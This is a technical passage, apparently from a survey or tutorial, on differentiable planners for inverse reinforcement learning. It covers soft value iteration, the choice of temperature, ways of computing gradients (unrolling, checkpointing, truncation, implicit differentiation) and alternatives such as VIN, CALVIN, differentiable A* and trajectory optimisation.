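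Guaranteeing accurate values can require a much larger β. *Second-Order Smooth Planning with Optimal-Transport Bellman Smoothing* (2026) analyses a family of backups that includes log-sum-exp. For log-sum-exp, the paper's condition on β amounts to the earlier error bound of log|A|/(β(1 − γ)). With nine actions and γ = 0.98, an error of at most 1 requires a β of at least 110. At that β, an action only 0.1 worse than the best receives about 0.00002 times as much gradient as the best action. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the actions tie at every step, so a much smaller β may give a good plan on a real map.

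### Reward scale and annealing

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged, both for log-sum-exp and for the Boltzmann average. A reward network that can scale up its outputs can therefore make the planner greedier without any change to β. The SVIN has no temperature setting, but if the demonstrators nearly always take the best action, training can lower the loss by enlarging the differences between rewards. The planner then starts out soft and becomes greedier as it learns.

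Annealing does this deliberately, starting with a small β and raising it during training. It works as intended only if something else holds the reward scale fixed, such as a penalty on large weights or a known reward for one type of terrain. Otherwise the network can shrink its rewards to cancel the change. The last part of training should use the final β, because rewards that fit the demonstrations at one β may not fit them at another.

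There is little evidence that annealing β improves on a well-chosen constant. Song and colleagues gradually raised β in deep Q-learning with the Boltzmann average, and the resulting policy was no better than with a fixed value. The best fixed value varied between games. In one set of runs on Asterix, the average score was 3,477 at β = 1, 10,266 at β = 5 and 6,588 at β = 10, compared with 5,524 when the maximum replaced the Boltzmann average. On Seaquest, β = 1 scored only 272, and β = 10 was best with 6,254. These programs estimated their values from experience, so the scores do not carry over to a planner with known transitions, but it still seems sensible to try several constants before building a schedule.

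### Training softly and acting greedily

Pflueger and colleagues use soft backups throughout but draw their test paths by taking the highest-value action in each square. This removes the randomness from the path but leaves any bias in the values, because the planner still computed them with soft backups. Another option is to discard the soft values after training and plan again with greedy backups on the learned reward.

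Taking the best action under soft values can lead to a different route than greedy backups on the same reward. Suppose that 40% of travellers take a single route through one valley, and the other 60% split evenly between two routes through another. With the rewards of those two routes fixed at 0 and β = 1, the log-sum-exp planner learns a reward of 0.288 for the single route. The second valley has a soft value of 0.693, so the best action under the soft values leads there. Greedy backups choose the single route, because 0.288 is more than 0.

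Both answers are correct, because most travellers went to the second valley but the single route was the most popular of the three. In general, when transitions are deterministic and γ = 1, the action with the highest log-sum-exp value is the most likely next move, and the greedy plan is the most likely complete route. Pflueger and colleagues score individual moves, which favours the soft values. Someone who has to commit to a complete route in advance should plan again with greedy backups.

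## Computing the gradient when there are many backups

Backpropagation through the planner uses the policy from every backup, so the program has to keep K tables in memory until the backward pass reaches them. The running example has only two small tables, but on a large map with hundreds of backups, the tables can fill a graphics card's memory. Forward accumulation avoids storing the tables by computing derivatives alongside the values. Truncation backpropagates through only the last few backups, and implicit differentiation needs only the converged values.

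### Forward accumulation

Differentiating the log-sum-exp backup with respect to a single weight θⱼ gives

∂V(s)/∂θⱼ = Σₐ π(a|s) [ ∂r(s,a)/∂θⱼ + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) ∂V(s′)/∂θⱼ ].

A program can therefore keep one derivative per weight at every state, update it in the same backup as the value, and overwrite the old one. In the running example, the derivatives after the second backup are:

| State | a | b | c | d |
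|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | 0 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| s0 | 0.427 | 0.157 | 0.259 | 0.157 |

Here log π(down|s0) equals V(s2) − V(s0), so its gradient is the row for s2 minus the row for s0. Apart from rounding, this gives the same numbers as the backward pass.

Li and colleagues call their version Bellman Gradient Iteration. It runs the soft backups until the values converge, then repeatedly applies the formula above with the final action probabilities until the derivatives converge too. They timed one gradient step on a single processor core.

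| States | Seconds per gradient step (log-sum-exp) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.093 |
| 400 | 2.09 |
| 1,600 | 54.1 |
| 6,400 | 1,398 |
| 14,400 | 7,036 |

The p-norm version was slower at every size and took 8,690 seconds at the largest. At almost two hours per step, the 1,000 steps that Li and colleagues used on their 5 × 5 grids would take 81 days.

Up to 6,400 states, quadrupling the number of states made the running time 22 to 26 times as long. The algorithm treats every state as a possible successor of every action, which alone makes the work grow 16-fold. The rest may come from extra sweeps or extra weights. There could be more weights because the reward features in this test encode distances to coloured objects, and a larger grid has more possible distances.

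As in the forward pass, most of this work is unnecessary on a grid. With 14,400 states, a program that listed only the possible successors, about four per move, would do roughly 1/3,600 of the multiplications and would not need to store a transition table with over 800 million entries. Forward accumulation could therefore be much faster here than the timings suggest.

Forward accumulation still takes more computation as the number of weights grows. With 14,400 states and one weight per state, every backup has to update 207 million derivatives, one for each pair of state and weight. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) gives standard figures for differentiating one iteration of an algorithm. Forward accumulation takes 2 to 2.5 times as much computation as the iteration itself for each weight, while a backward pass takes 3 to 4 times as much for all the weights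 together. A backward pass is therefore faster with as few as two weights, but forward accumulation may still suit a reward with a handful of features, because its memory use does not grow with K.

### Unrolling and checkpointing

Unrolling treats the K backups as K layers and runs the backward pass described earlier. That pass uses the softmax policy from each backup, a table with one number per state and action. On a 128 × 128 map with nine actions, each table takes 0.59 MB in single precision. With 150 backups and 32 maps in a training batch, the total is 2.8 GB, and automatic differentiation libraries often keep several such tables per backup. Storing only the state values and recomputing the policy from them during the backward pass reduces the total to about 0.3 GB.

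Checkpointing saves more memory. Suppose K is 144 and the program keeps only every twelfth table of values. The backward pass starts from the last checkpoint, recomputes the twelve backups after it, backpropagates through them and discards them. It then does the same from the previous checkpoint, and so on. The program holds at most about 24 tables at once, instead of 144. In general, with checkpoints √K backups apart, it holds about 2√K tables.

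The gradient is exactly the same as without checkpoints, but nearly every backup runs twice. If the backward pass takes 3 to 4 times as long as the forward pass, this adds 20 to 25% to the total time.

### Why log-sum-exp gradients cannot explode

The total absolute error on the action values cannot grow as it passes backward through log-sum-exp backups, whereas the error in a deep network can grow at every layer until the gradient is useless. Passing the errors to the successor states multiplies the total by at most γ, because the transition probabilities for each action add up to 1. Splitting each state's error among its actions then leaves the total unchanged, because the softmax probabilities also add up to 1.

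For one recorded action, the errors start with a total of 2β(1 − π(a|s)), which is less than 2β. The derivatives with respect to all the rewards therefore have a combined size of less than

2β(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2β/(1 − γ),

however large K is. With β = 1 and γ = 0.98, the limit is 100. If γ = 1, the limit is 2βK. A neural reward network can still have exploding gradients of its own.

The Boltzmann average lacks this protection because its weights can be negative and their absolute values can add up to more than 1. In the stay-or-leave problem with a reward of 0.29 for staying, the expected discounted number of stays under the converged policy is 2.8, but the value changes 14 times as fast as the reward. This rate grows without limit as the reward approaches the point just below 0.30 where the lower fixed point disappears.

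Log-sum-exp gradients have the opposite weakness, as distant rewards receive very little gradient. Discounting explains only part of this, since 31 steps at γ = 0.98 still leave a factor of 0.53. The signal also shrinks with the probability of each step, as it does in the forward pass. Much of what remains cancels, because the first move often makes little difference to the expected visits far from the starting point.

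### Derivatives can converge later than values

Mehmood and colleagues study the derivatives of any smooth update that brings two sets of values closer together by a fixed factor. For log-sum-exp backups that factor is γ, and their bound on the error of the derivative after k backups becomes

γᵏ × (initial derivative error) + kγᵏ⁻¹ × Γ × (initial value error).

Γ measures how quickly the derivative of a backup changes as the values change. A larger β raises Γ because it makes the policy more sensitive to the values.

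The factor kγᵏ⁻¹ grows before it shrinks. At γ = 0.98 it peaks at about 18.6 after 50 backups, is still 7.4 after 150, and falls below 1 only after about 280. The corresponding factor for the values, γᵏ, is already 0.05 after 150. So the derivative may still be far from its limit when the values seem to have nearly converged. The factor gives only an upper bound on the error, so the error need not rise, but Mehmood and colleagues show that it does rise in a regularised least-squares problem solved by gradient descent.

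This matters only if the K backups are meant to approximate a converged plan. If K is part of the model, as with a real deadline, the unrolled gradient is exact for the planner the program runs.

### Backpropagating through the last few backups

Truncation runs all K backups but stores only the last m of them. The backward pass stops there and treats the earlier values as constants. The missing part of the gradient has a total size of at most

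2β(γᵐ + γᵐ⁺¹ + …) = 2βγᵐ/(1 − γ),

which is γᵐ times the limit for the full gradient. At γ = 0.98, γᵐ is 0.82 for m = 10, 0.36 for m = 50 and 0.05 for m = 150. Keeping only a few backups can therefore discard most of the gradient. In the running example, m = 1 gives a log-likelihood gradient of (0, 0, −0.622, +0.622). It contains nothing from the choice at s0, so the rewards for a and b never change.

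The bias affects rewards far from the demonstrations. A square m or more moves from every demonstrated state gets no gradient. The reward at the goal can still rise if the demonstrations reach the goal, because their last few steps are close enough to it. The bigger problem is losing information about places the demonstrators avoided from far away.

The truncated gradient is still zero at the true reward if the demonstrators follow the planner's softmax and there are enough data. Under these conditions, the errors on the action values average to zero in every visited state, and the rest of the gradient consists of these errors passed backwards. With few data or a wrong model, the full and truncated gradients generally reach zero at different rewards.

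The time saved can be used to run more backups. Mehmood and colleagues fix the total computing time and assume that differentiating an iteration takes three times as long as running it. Leaving 100 of 500 iterations out of the backward pass then frees enough time for 300 more forward iterations, so the program runs 800 and differentiates the last 400. For a planner with γ = 0.98 and K = 150, the same 20% cut means running 240 backups and differentiating the last 120. In their bound, the factor multiplying the initial derivative error rises from 0.05 to 0.09, while the factor multiplying the initial value error falls from 7.4 to 0.96. They show how to choose the best cut from this bound, but doing so requires constants that are usually unknown.

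A simpler way to get a similar benefit is to start each run of the planner from the values it computed at the previous gradient step. The rewards have changed only a little since then, so this removes most of the early backups, where the derivatives are least reliable. The program has to store a separate table of values for each map and goal. This warm start is unsuitable if K is a real limit on the number of actions, because the starting values would add rewards from beyond that limit.

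### Implicit differentiation

Once the values have converged, another backup changes neither them nor their derivatives. The formula for forward accumulation then has the same unknowns on both sides. Write P_π(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s)P(s′|s,a) for the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. Moving the unknowns to the left gives

(I − γP_π) ∂V/∂θⱼ = Rⱼ, where Rⱼ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) ∂r(s,a)/∂θⱼ

and I is the identity matrix. When γ is below 1, this system has exactly one solution, because each row of γP_π adds up to at most γ.

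Solving it separately for every weight would be as slow as forward accumulation. Bellman Gradient Iteration does exactly that, since it holds the converged policy fixed while it computes the derivatives. The transposed system gives the derivatives for all the rewards in one solve:

```
e(s,a) ← β(n(s)π(a|s) − n(s,a))
b(s′) ← γ Σ P(s′|s,a) e(s,a)                    (sum over all s and a)
w ← b
repeat until w stops changing:
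    w(s′) ← b(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) π(a|s) w(s)   (sum over all s and a)
gR(s,a) ← e(s,a) + π(a|s) w(s)
```

As before, n(s) and n(s,a) count the demonstrated visits and actions. The program discards whatever reaches a terminal state. The loop solves (I − γP_πᵀ)w = b. It needs only the final policy and two numbers per state, so its memory does not depend on K.

Divided by β, the solution w(s) is the discounted number of later visits to s expected under the policy, minus the number expected after the recorded actions. In the running example, w is 0.584 at s1 and −0.584 at s2, because the policy visits s1 with probability 0.584 and s2 with probability 0.416, while the demonstrator went to s2. Multiplying w by the softmax probabilities and adding the errors from s2 gives the same gradient as unrolling.

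Zeng and colleagues obtain the derivative of the action values by expanding it one time step after another. In matrix form, this expansion is

(I − γP_π)⁻¹ = I + γP_π + (γP_π)² + …

Each pass through the loop adds one more term, so stopping early gives a truncated gradient at the converged values, with the same bound on its bias.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) derived the system for log-sum-exp values and proved that each iteration shrinks the error by a factor of γ. By their count, solving the system directly takes on the order of (|S||A|)³ operations per weight, and one iteration takes on the order of (|S||A|)². Both take far fewer operations in the version above, because it has one unknown per state instead of one per state-action pair, and because most of the matrix is zero on a grid.

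Herman and colleagues also used the linear system to learn the transition probabilities P. The matrix stays the same, and the right-hand side gains a term for the change in P. They tested this on navigation over satellite images, where movement was less reliable in forest than on open ground. Learning the transitions and rewards together predicted new demonstrations better than first estimating the transitions from counts and then learning the reward, and needed fewer training demonstrations.

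Economists used this approach before IRL existed. Rust's 1987 nested fixed point estimator solves the same soft Bellman equation to convergence in an inner loop. An outer loop then adjusts the reward parameters, using derivatives obtained from the solved equation.

### What happens before convergence

The linear system is valid only at the fixed point. In the stay-or-leave problem with a reward of 0.2 for staying, γ = 0.98, β = 1 and log-sum-exp backups, the value is 3.29 after ten backups, while its limit is about 10. Unrolling those ten backups gives a derivative of 6.1 with respect to the reward for staying, which is correct for a planner that runs ten backups. At convergence, the correct derivative is 49.9. Solving the linear system with the policy from the tenth backup gives 17.0, which is wrong both for the ten-backup planner and at convergence.

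A program should therefore check that the action probabilities have settled before it uses this method. If γ = 1, the policy must also eventually reach the end of the episode from every state, or the visitation counts are infinite. With the Boltzmann average, the derivative weights replace π in the matrix, and the system has no unique solution where a fixed point disappears.

### Unrolled and implicit planners on mazes

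Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, compared the two methods on mazes of 15 × 15, 27 × 27 and 49 × 49 squares. For each size they generated 10,000 training, 2,000 validation and 2,000 test maps, and trained with five random seeds on graphics cards with 11 GB of memory. They used the VIN and two more elaborate variants: SymVIN, which builds in the symmetries of the grid, and ConvGPPN, which replaces the maximum with a gated recurrent unit.

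The unrolled planners had 30, 50 or 80 layers, and the implicit planners ran the same numbers of forward iterations but always 15 backward iterations. For the backward iterations, Zhao and colleagues used Anderson acceleration, which combines several recent estimates to reach the solution sooner.

| Planner | Unrolled | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| VIN | ran at every size and depth, little affected by depth | similar |
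| SymVIN | ran at every size, but some runs diverged with 50 and 80 layers | more stable |
| ConvGPPN | unstable with 50 layers on 27 × 27; out of memory with 80 layers on 27 × 27 and with 50 and 80 on 49 × 49 | ran in every setting, with near-perfect success on 49 × 49 |

The paper is inconsistent about ConvGPPN on the largest mazes. Its list of memory failures starts at 50 layers, but according to a later passage, the planner could not run even with 30.

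The implicit planners' backward pass took the same time regardless of the number of forward iterations, while the unrolled planners' backward pass took longer as iterations were added. With about 10 forward iterations, both kinds performed worse, and the implicit planners' performance dropped more. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to values that were too far from the fixed point. They recommend implicit differentiation when the forward pass runs for at least roughly 30 to 50 iterations.

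They also tested the planners on moving a two-jointed arm and on navigation from camera images. The table shows average success rates in per cent, with the unrolled planner first and the implicit one second. Each average covers all three depths, so it includes the runs that diverged.

| Planner | Arm, 18 × 18 map | Arm, 36 × 36 map | Arm, from images | Navigation, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
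| VIN | 89.7 / 80.5 | 74.8 / 56.3 | 81.0 / 77.2 | 66.1 / 62.5 |
| SymVIN | 55.2 / 99.6 | 65.7 / 98.5 | 82.2 / 87.6 | 96.0 / 86.4 |
| ConvGPPN | 79.7 / 97.3 | 70.6 / 93.6 | 70.2 / 92.6 | 81.8 / 98.9 |

Implicit differentiation helped ConvGPPN on all four tasks and SymVIN on three. The unrolled version of the VIN, which is the closest of the three to value iteration, had the higher average on all four tasks, although the results varied a lot between runs.

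These are neural planners with learned transitions, so only some of the findings carry over to exact soft value iteration. Zhao and colleagues explain that the divergence comes mainly from the forward iterations, which may not converge to a fixed point when the network learns its own transition weights. Log-sum-exp backups always converge to one when the transitions are known and γ is below 1.

The memory failures also depend on the networks' many internal channels. For a batch of 32 mazes of 49 × 49 squares, an exact planner with four actions would need about 100 MB to store its policy at each of 80 backups, less than 1% of the card's memory.

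The choice of 15 backward iterations may not carry over either. At γ = 0.98, running plain iteration 15 times guarantees only that the error falls to 74% of its initial size. The error falls faster if the policy soon reaches the end of the episode or the program uses Anderson acceleration. Monitoring how much w changes between iterations is safer than fixing the number of iterations in advance.

### Recent results from other fields

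In *From Sequential to Recursive*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compare the unrolled and implicit gradients in systems where a prediction and an optimised decision feed back into each other. They prove that the unrolled gradient approaches the implicit one as the number of iterations grows, provided that the iteration converges and the powers of its derivative matrix shrink towards zero. A log-sum-exp planner with γ below 1 meets both conditions.

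Their experiments support this. On the largest problem of matching drivers and riders, the average error was 0.170 with unrolling and 0.171 with implicit differentiation, but an epoch of training took 2,704 seconds with unrolling and 1,867 with implicit differentiation. On the medium-sized problem, an epoch took 432 seconds with unrolling and 65 with implicit differentiation. Implicit differentiation was consistently faster across their problems, but the speedup varied too much to predict how much time it would save for a planner.

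Training may not need full convergence from the start. Bhatia, Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *PRDP*, trained neural networks through iterative physics solvers. Their method starts with very few solver iterations, adds more when the validation error stops improving, and stops adding them once they no longer help. It works with both unrolled and implicit gradients.

In a heat-flow problem, the solver needed 25 iterations to converge, but the network's accuracy stopped improving beyond 10. With only one or two, training made the network worse than it was at the start. In the hardest test, a fluid simulation, the method cut training time by 62%.

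A planner could raise K in the same way. Unlike in a physics solver, though, a distant goal has no effect on a planner's policy when there are too few backups. The learned reward may also compensate for a K that is too small. The last part of training should therefore use the same K as the finished system.

### Which method to use

In the table, N is the number of weights, m is the number of backups that truncation keeps, and n is the number of iterations used to solve the linear system. Memory is measured in tables that hold one number per state. Time is the work beyond the forward pass, measured in backups and ignoring constant factors.

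| Method | Memory | Time | Resulting gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward accumulation | N | K × N | exact for K backups |
| Unrolling, storing values only | K | K | exact for K backups |
| Unrolling with checkpoints | 2√K | 2K | exact for K backups |
| Truncation | m | m | lacks rewards m or more moves away |
| Implicit differentiation | a few, plus the policy | n | exact at convergence, if n is large enough |

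Unrolling is the best starting point when K is at most a few hundred and the map has tens of thousands of states. It works with every soft backup and does not require value iteration to converge. If memory runs out, checkpointing is the best next step because it leaves the gradient unchanged.

Implicit differentiation is worth the extra programming when K reaches the thousands or when the planner runs until its values converge. On a map of 1,000 × 1,000 squares with 2,000 backups, unrolling needs 8 GB for the values alone, and checkpointing needs about 0.36 GB. Implicit differentiation needs about 50 MB with nine actions, most of it for the policy. It is suitable only with log-sum-exp or mellowmax, and only if doubling K hardly changes the action probabilities. If the probabilities still change, or if K is a real deadline, unrolling with checkpoints is the right choice even on a map of this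 size.

Forward accumulation makes sense for a reward with only a few weights. Truncation is the last resort when the values have not converged and even checkpointing takes too much time or memory. Before relying on truncation, a programmer should compare the truncated gradient with the full gradient on a small map, using the same γ and routes of realistic length.

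## Other planners that pass gradients, and methods that avoid differentiating the planner

Soft value iteration needs known transition probabilities and a table with one value per state. A rover's map provides both, but a robot in an unfamiliar building may have neither, because it has not seen the whole building and cannot list every position of its joints. Some planners drop one of these requirements and still pass gradients, and some methods learn a reward without differentiating a planner. These alternatives differ in whether someone has to supply the transitions, whether the learned reward would still work elsewhere, which state spaces they can handle, how much computation a gradient takes, and how they fail.

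### Learning the transitions too

The VIN of Tamar and colleagues learns its transitions along with the reward. On a grid it works in four steps.

1. A convolutional network turns the observation, such as an overhead image, into a reward map R̂ of the same size.
2. For each action, two learned 3 × 3 filters combine the rewards and current values of the neighbouring squares: Q(s,a) = Σ_δ [ Fₐ(δ) R̂(s+δ) + Gₐ(δ) V(s+δ) ], where δ runs over the square itself and its eight neighbours.
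3. The largest Q in each square becomes its new value. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 K times.
4. A softmax turns the Q values at the robot's own square into action probabilities, and training compares these with the recorded action.

Unlike the fixed kernels of an exact planner, the entries of Gₐ can be any numbers, including negative ones, and training adjusts both them and the reward with the same loss.

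This works well on simple maps. In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, Ishida and Henriques reproduced the original grid experiments, in which the obstacles were convex blocks, and describe the VIN's performance as near-perfect. The VIN did much worse when they tested it on mazes.

### Why the learned map need not be a reward

Suppose a VIN learns the map (1, 0, 0.5, 0) for actions a, b, c and d in the running example, with a reward filter that multiplies by 1. The map (−1, 0, −0.5, 0) with a filter that multiplies by −1 gives the same action values, policy and loss, so both versions fit the demonstrations equally well. But an ordinary planner given the second map as its reward would avoid a and c, the two best actions under the first map.

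The network can also shift the whole map by one square and shift the filter back to compensate. It learns a latent decision problem, whose states, moves and rewards only have to produce the right actions together. The trained network can still plan on new maps as long as its parts stay together, but taking the reward map out and using it elsewhere is unsafe. The SVIN avoids this problem because its transitions are fixed in advance and only the reward can change.

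### Walls and mazes

Like any planner with the same filters everywhere, the VIN can discourage collisions only through low rewards. In a maze, these penalties must be very large. If each move has a reward of −1 and the way round a wall takes 60 moves, entering the wall square must have a reward below −59 to make the detour worthwhile. Ishida and Henriques trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and found that in 24.6% of states it did not score every legal move above every collision.

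Gated Path Planning Networks (GPPN), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, replace the maximum over actions with a long short-term memory (LSTM) cell, a recurrent unit whose gates control how much stored information it keeps at each step. This makes the planner more flexible and gives it more parameters, but it also removes the last operation that tied its numbers to value iteration. Its output after K steps is therefore a set of hidden activations rather than an expected return.

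Ishida and Henriques took the opposite approach and added constraints. Their planner, the Collision Avoidance Long-term Value Iteration Network (CALVIN), learns three things separately: a motion model P̂ that is the same in every square, a number μ(s,a) between 0 and 1 for whether action a is possible in s, and the rewards. Leaving aside the special action that ends the task, its action values are

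Q(s,a) = μ(s,a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′−s|a) V(s′) ] + (1 − μ(s,a)) r_F,

where r_F is the reward for a failed action. When μ is 0, no value from the far side of the wall gets through, however large it is. Two additional losses train the motion model on the moves in the demonstrations and the availability scores on the recorded actions. With CALVIN, the share of states where some collision scored as high as a legal move fell to 1.6%.

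The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the target in unseen 15 × 15 mazes, averaged over three random seeds. The second number in each cell comes from training with extra weight on the steps near the target, which are scarce in long exploratory runs.

| Task | VIN | GPPN | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole maze visible | 75.6 / 77.5 | 91.3 / 96.6 | 99.0 / 99.7 |
| Only nearby squares visible | 3.6 / 1.7 | 8.5 / 11.3 | 48.0 / 92.2 |
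| Robot also has to turn | 11.0 / 15.2 | 14.5 / 28.5 | 90.0 / 93.7 |

The VIN's 75.6% has a standard deviation of 20.6 points, so some seeds did far better than others. In the lower two rows, where the results are clearer, the constraints matter much more than the GPPN's extra capacity.

CALVIN's advantage shrinks on real images. In simulated 3D mazes built on an 8 × 8 layout, where all three methods built their maps from camera images in the same way, CALVIN reached the target in 69.2% of runs, compared with 41.2% for the VIN and 33.3% for the GPPN. On photographs a robot took in real buildings, CALVIN's success rate in unseen buildings was 47.6%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, compared with 45.0% for the VIN and 44.0% for the GPPN. Ishida and Henriques do not consider the difference conclusive. Their system also assumes that the robot knows its own position and the depth of every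 pixel.

CALVIN's rewards are easier to interpret than the VIN's because its motion model is a probability distribution, which cannot flip the sign of a reward. The reward may still miss some of the demonstrators' preferences. Since μ learns partly from which actions the demonstrators took, it could mark a legal move that they disliked as impossible. Using only the reward in another planner would then lose that preference. The published tests would not reveal this, because they measure whether the robot arrives.

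### Very deep networks

The number of layers a VIN needs depends on the length of the route, which can grow with the area of a maze. A 15 × 15 maze with one-square corridors and no loops has 97 open squares, and a 49 × 49 maze has 1,151. A route through most of the larger maze would need hundreds of layers, although typical routes are much shorter. Zhao and colleagues achieved near-perfect success on 49 × 49 mazes with at most 80 layers, using a GPPN variant and implicit differentiation.

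Adding layers to a VIN is riskier than adding log-sum-exp backups to an exact planner, where the backpropagated gradient cannot grow. In a VIN, the learned filters determine whether it grows. If the absolute weights in each value filter sum to 0.9, at most 0.003% of the gradient remains after 100 layers. If they sum to 1.1, the gradient can grow almost 14,000-fold. A very deep VIN therefore needs either limits on its filters or a shorter path for the gradient, such as skip connections. Each extra layer also lets more value leak through walls.

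### Searching only the promising states

Value iteration updates the whole map even if the robot will cross only a small part of it. Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov (2020), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning*, replaced it with A\*, a standard shortest-path search. They use costs instead of rewards, assume that every move has a known and certain result, and require every cost to be at least zero. The search runs backwards from the goal:

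1. Give the goal a cost of 0 and every other state an infinite cost.
2. Among the unfinished states, choose the one with the lowest sum of its cost to the goal and an estimated cost from the robot to it. Mark it as finished, and lower the costs of the states that lead to it if going through it is cheaper.
3. Stop when every state the robot can reach in one move is finished.

The robot now has the exact minimum route cost Q after each first move. A softmax of −Q gives the action probabilities. This assumes that the demonstrator knows the best routes but sometimes takes a worse action.

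The gradient is simple because the cost of a route is a sum:

∂Q(s,a)/∂c(x,u) = 1 if the cheapest route after taking a in s uses action u in state x, and 0 otherwise.

A program finds these entries by following the lowest-cost route from each first move. Wang and colleagues call the result a subgradient. It is strictly a supergradient, because the minimum of several sums is concave in the costs, but the distinction matters only where two routes tie.

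In the running example, setting each final action's cost to 1 minus its reward gives costs of (0, 1, 0.5, 1) and doesn't change any choice. From s0, the lowest-cost route up uses a and the lowest-cost route down uses c. Adding the contribution from the demonstrator's choice in s2 gives a log-likelihood gradient of (−0.622, 0, 0, +0.622) with respect to the rewards. Greedy backups with a softmax output give the same gradient, so the search obtains it with less computation but has the same weakness.

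On a 16 × 16 grid, choosing one action took 2.7 milliseconds, compared with 5.8 for DeepMaxEnt, the deep maximum entropy method from 2015. On a 64 × 64 grid it took 3.1 milliseconds, compared with 19.7. But DeepMaxEnt ran as many backups as the map had squares, or 4,096 on the larger grid. Most routes need far fewer, so reducing the number of backups, K, would narrow the gap.

Training can also offset the saving. Wang and colleagues run a separate search for every recorded step because the map changes whenever the robot observes something new. If many demonstrations share a fixed map and goal, one run of value iteration covers all their states. The estimated cost in step 2 must also never exceed the true cost. If a neural network can output costs close to zero, the only safe estimate is also close to zero, and the search then spreads out in all directions.

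Wang and colleagues argue that a VIN scales poorly because it updates every state, but their experiments compare the search only with DeepMaxEnt. The first test used grids with empty ground, walls, lava and lawn, where the robot could see three squares ahead. The second used the driving simulator CARLA, with three towns for training and a fourth for testing.

| Test | Success, DeepMaxEnt | Success, search |
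|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 grid | 85.5% | 93.0% |
| 64 × 64 grid | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| CARLA, unseen town | 89% | 93% |

Unlike DeepMaxEnt, the search-based system also kept a running map of the kind of ground or object it had seen in each square. In CARLA, simply giving DeepMaxEnt the object labels lowered its success rate to 87%. The search-based system's better results could therefore come from the map, the planner or both. In the grid test, the demonstrations were also exact shortest paths, which suits a model that assumes the demonstrator knows the best route.

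### Optimising a continuous trajectory

A robot arm with seven joints has too many positions to store in a table. Even with only 50 positions per joint, there are about 780 billion combinations, and storing one value for each would take 3.1 terabytes, before including joint speeds. But a movement of 20 steps consists of 140 numbers, seven for each step. Trajectory optimisation adjusts those numbers directly until the objective stops improving. Model-predictive control (MPC) uses this to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, and then plans again from the new position.

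Such a planner can pass gradients by implicit differentiation. Let C(u,θ) be the cost of trajectory u under weights θ. At the best trajectory u\*, the derivative of C with respect to u is zero, and it has to stay zero when θ changes slightly. This gives

du\*/dθ = −(∂²C/∂u²)⁻¹ ∂²C/∂u∂θ.

For example, suppose a robot moves a distance u towards a target 1 metre away and minimises (u − 1)² + θu², where θ weights effort. At θ = 1, the best move is u\* = 0.5. The second derivative of the objective with respect to u is 4 and the mixed derivative is 2u = 1, so du\*/dθ = −0.25. If the demonstrator moved 0.8, the squared error (u\* − 0.8)² has a derivative with respect to θ of 2 × (−0.3) × (−0.25) = 0.15. Gradient descent therefore lowers θ towards 0.25, where u\* = 0.8.

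For the arm, the second derivative is a 140 × 140 matrix, which a computer can handle easily. The optimiser returns one trajectory rather than probabilities, so the loss has to measure that trajectory's distance from the demonstration.

The main danger is that the optimiser finds only a local optimum. If an obstacle can be passed on either side, the derivative describes only small changes to the route on the current side, so it can't be used to detect that a change in θ has made the other side better. The formula also fails when the matrix has no inverse, and it assumes smooth motion, an assumption that collisions and contacts can violate.

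Amos and colleagues published an early version of differentiable MPC in 2018. More recent work replaces the physical equations of motion with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. In *Joint World Action Models Through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026), a generator proposes a series of actions and the states they should lead to. An optimiser then uses the world model to search for actions that reach the goal while staying close to both proposals. The error in reaching the goal passes back through the optimised solution to the generator.

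Their comparison shows how much the gradient itself contributes. All versions in the table use the same world model, and the figures are average success rates on seven visual control tasks, with four random seeds.

| How the generator was trained | Success |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.9% |
| Plus the goal error of its own actions | 85.7% |
| Plus matching its proposed states to the predicted ones | 87.4% |
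| Imitation plus copying the optimiser's solutions | 88.0% |
| Imitation plus differentiating through the optimiser | 91.7% |

Copying the optimiser's solutions uses the same optimiser but not its derivative, so the derivative accounts for about 3.7 points. Running the optimiser online added 10.4 points before this training but only 1.3 afterwards, so the trained generator works almost as well without it.

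This system doesn't learn a reward. Its cost is always the squared distance between the final predicted state and the goal in the world model's internal representation. Learning a cost from demonstrations would mean adding adjustable weights to that formula and comparing the optimised trajectories with recorded ones. The learned cost would then mean little without the world model, a problem similar to the VIN's.

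Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026), in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, also backpropagate through a learned world model, but do so while the policy is in use. Before each action, the program simulates several short futures from the current state, adds up the predicted rewards and an estimated value for the last state, and adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the total. They report consistent gains over strong baselines on simulated walking and maze tasks. Generating the futures and backpropagating through them takes most of the computing time at each step. A faster world model that predicts each next state in a single step kept much of the gain in a fraction of the computing time.

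Here too the reward comes from elsewhere, since the data already contain a reward for every step and the program fits a network to those rewards. Using the same planner for IRL would require updating the estimated final value whenever the learned reward changes, because that estimate has the same role as the starting values in value iteration. If it stayed fixed, the learned reward would adjust to make up for the outdated estimate.

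### Estimating the gradient from samples

With log-sum-exp backups and the discount-weighted likelihood, the gradient is β times the difference between observed and expected discounted visits. A program can therefore estimate the gradient by running the policy and counting discounted visits, without differentiating the planner. This requires a simulator or the real environment, but not a table of transition probabilities.

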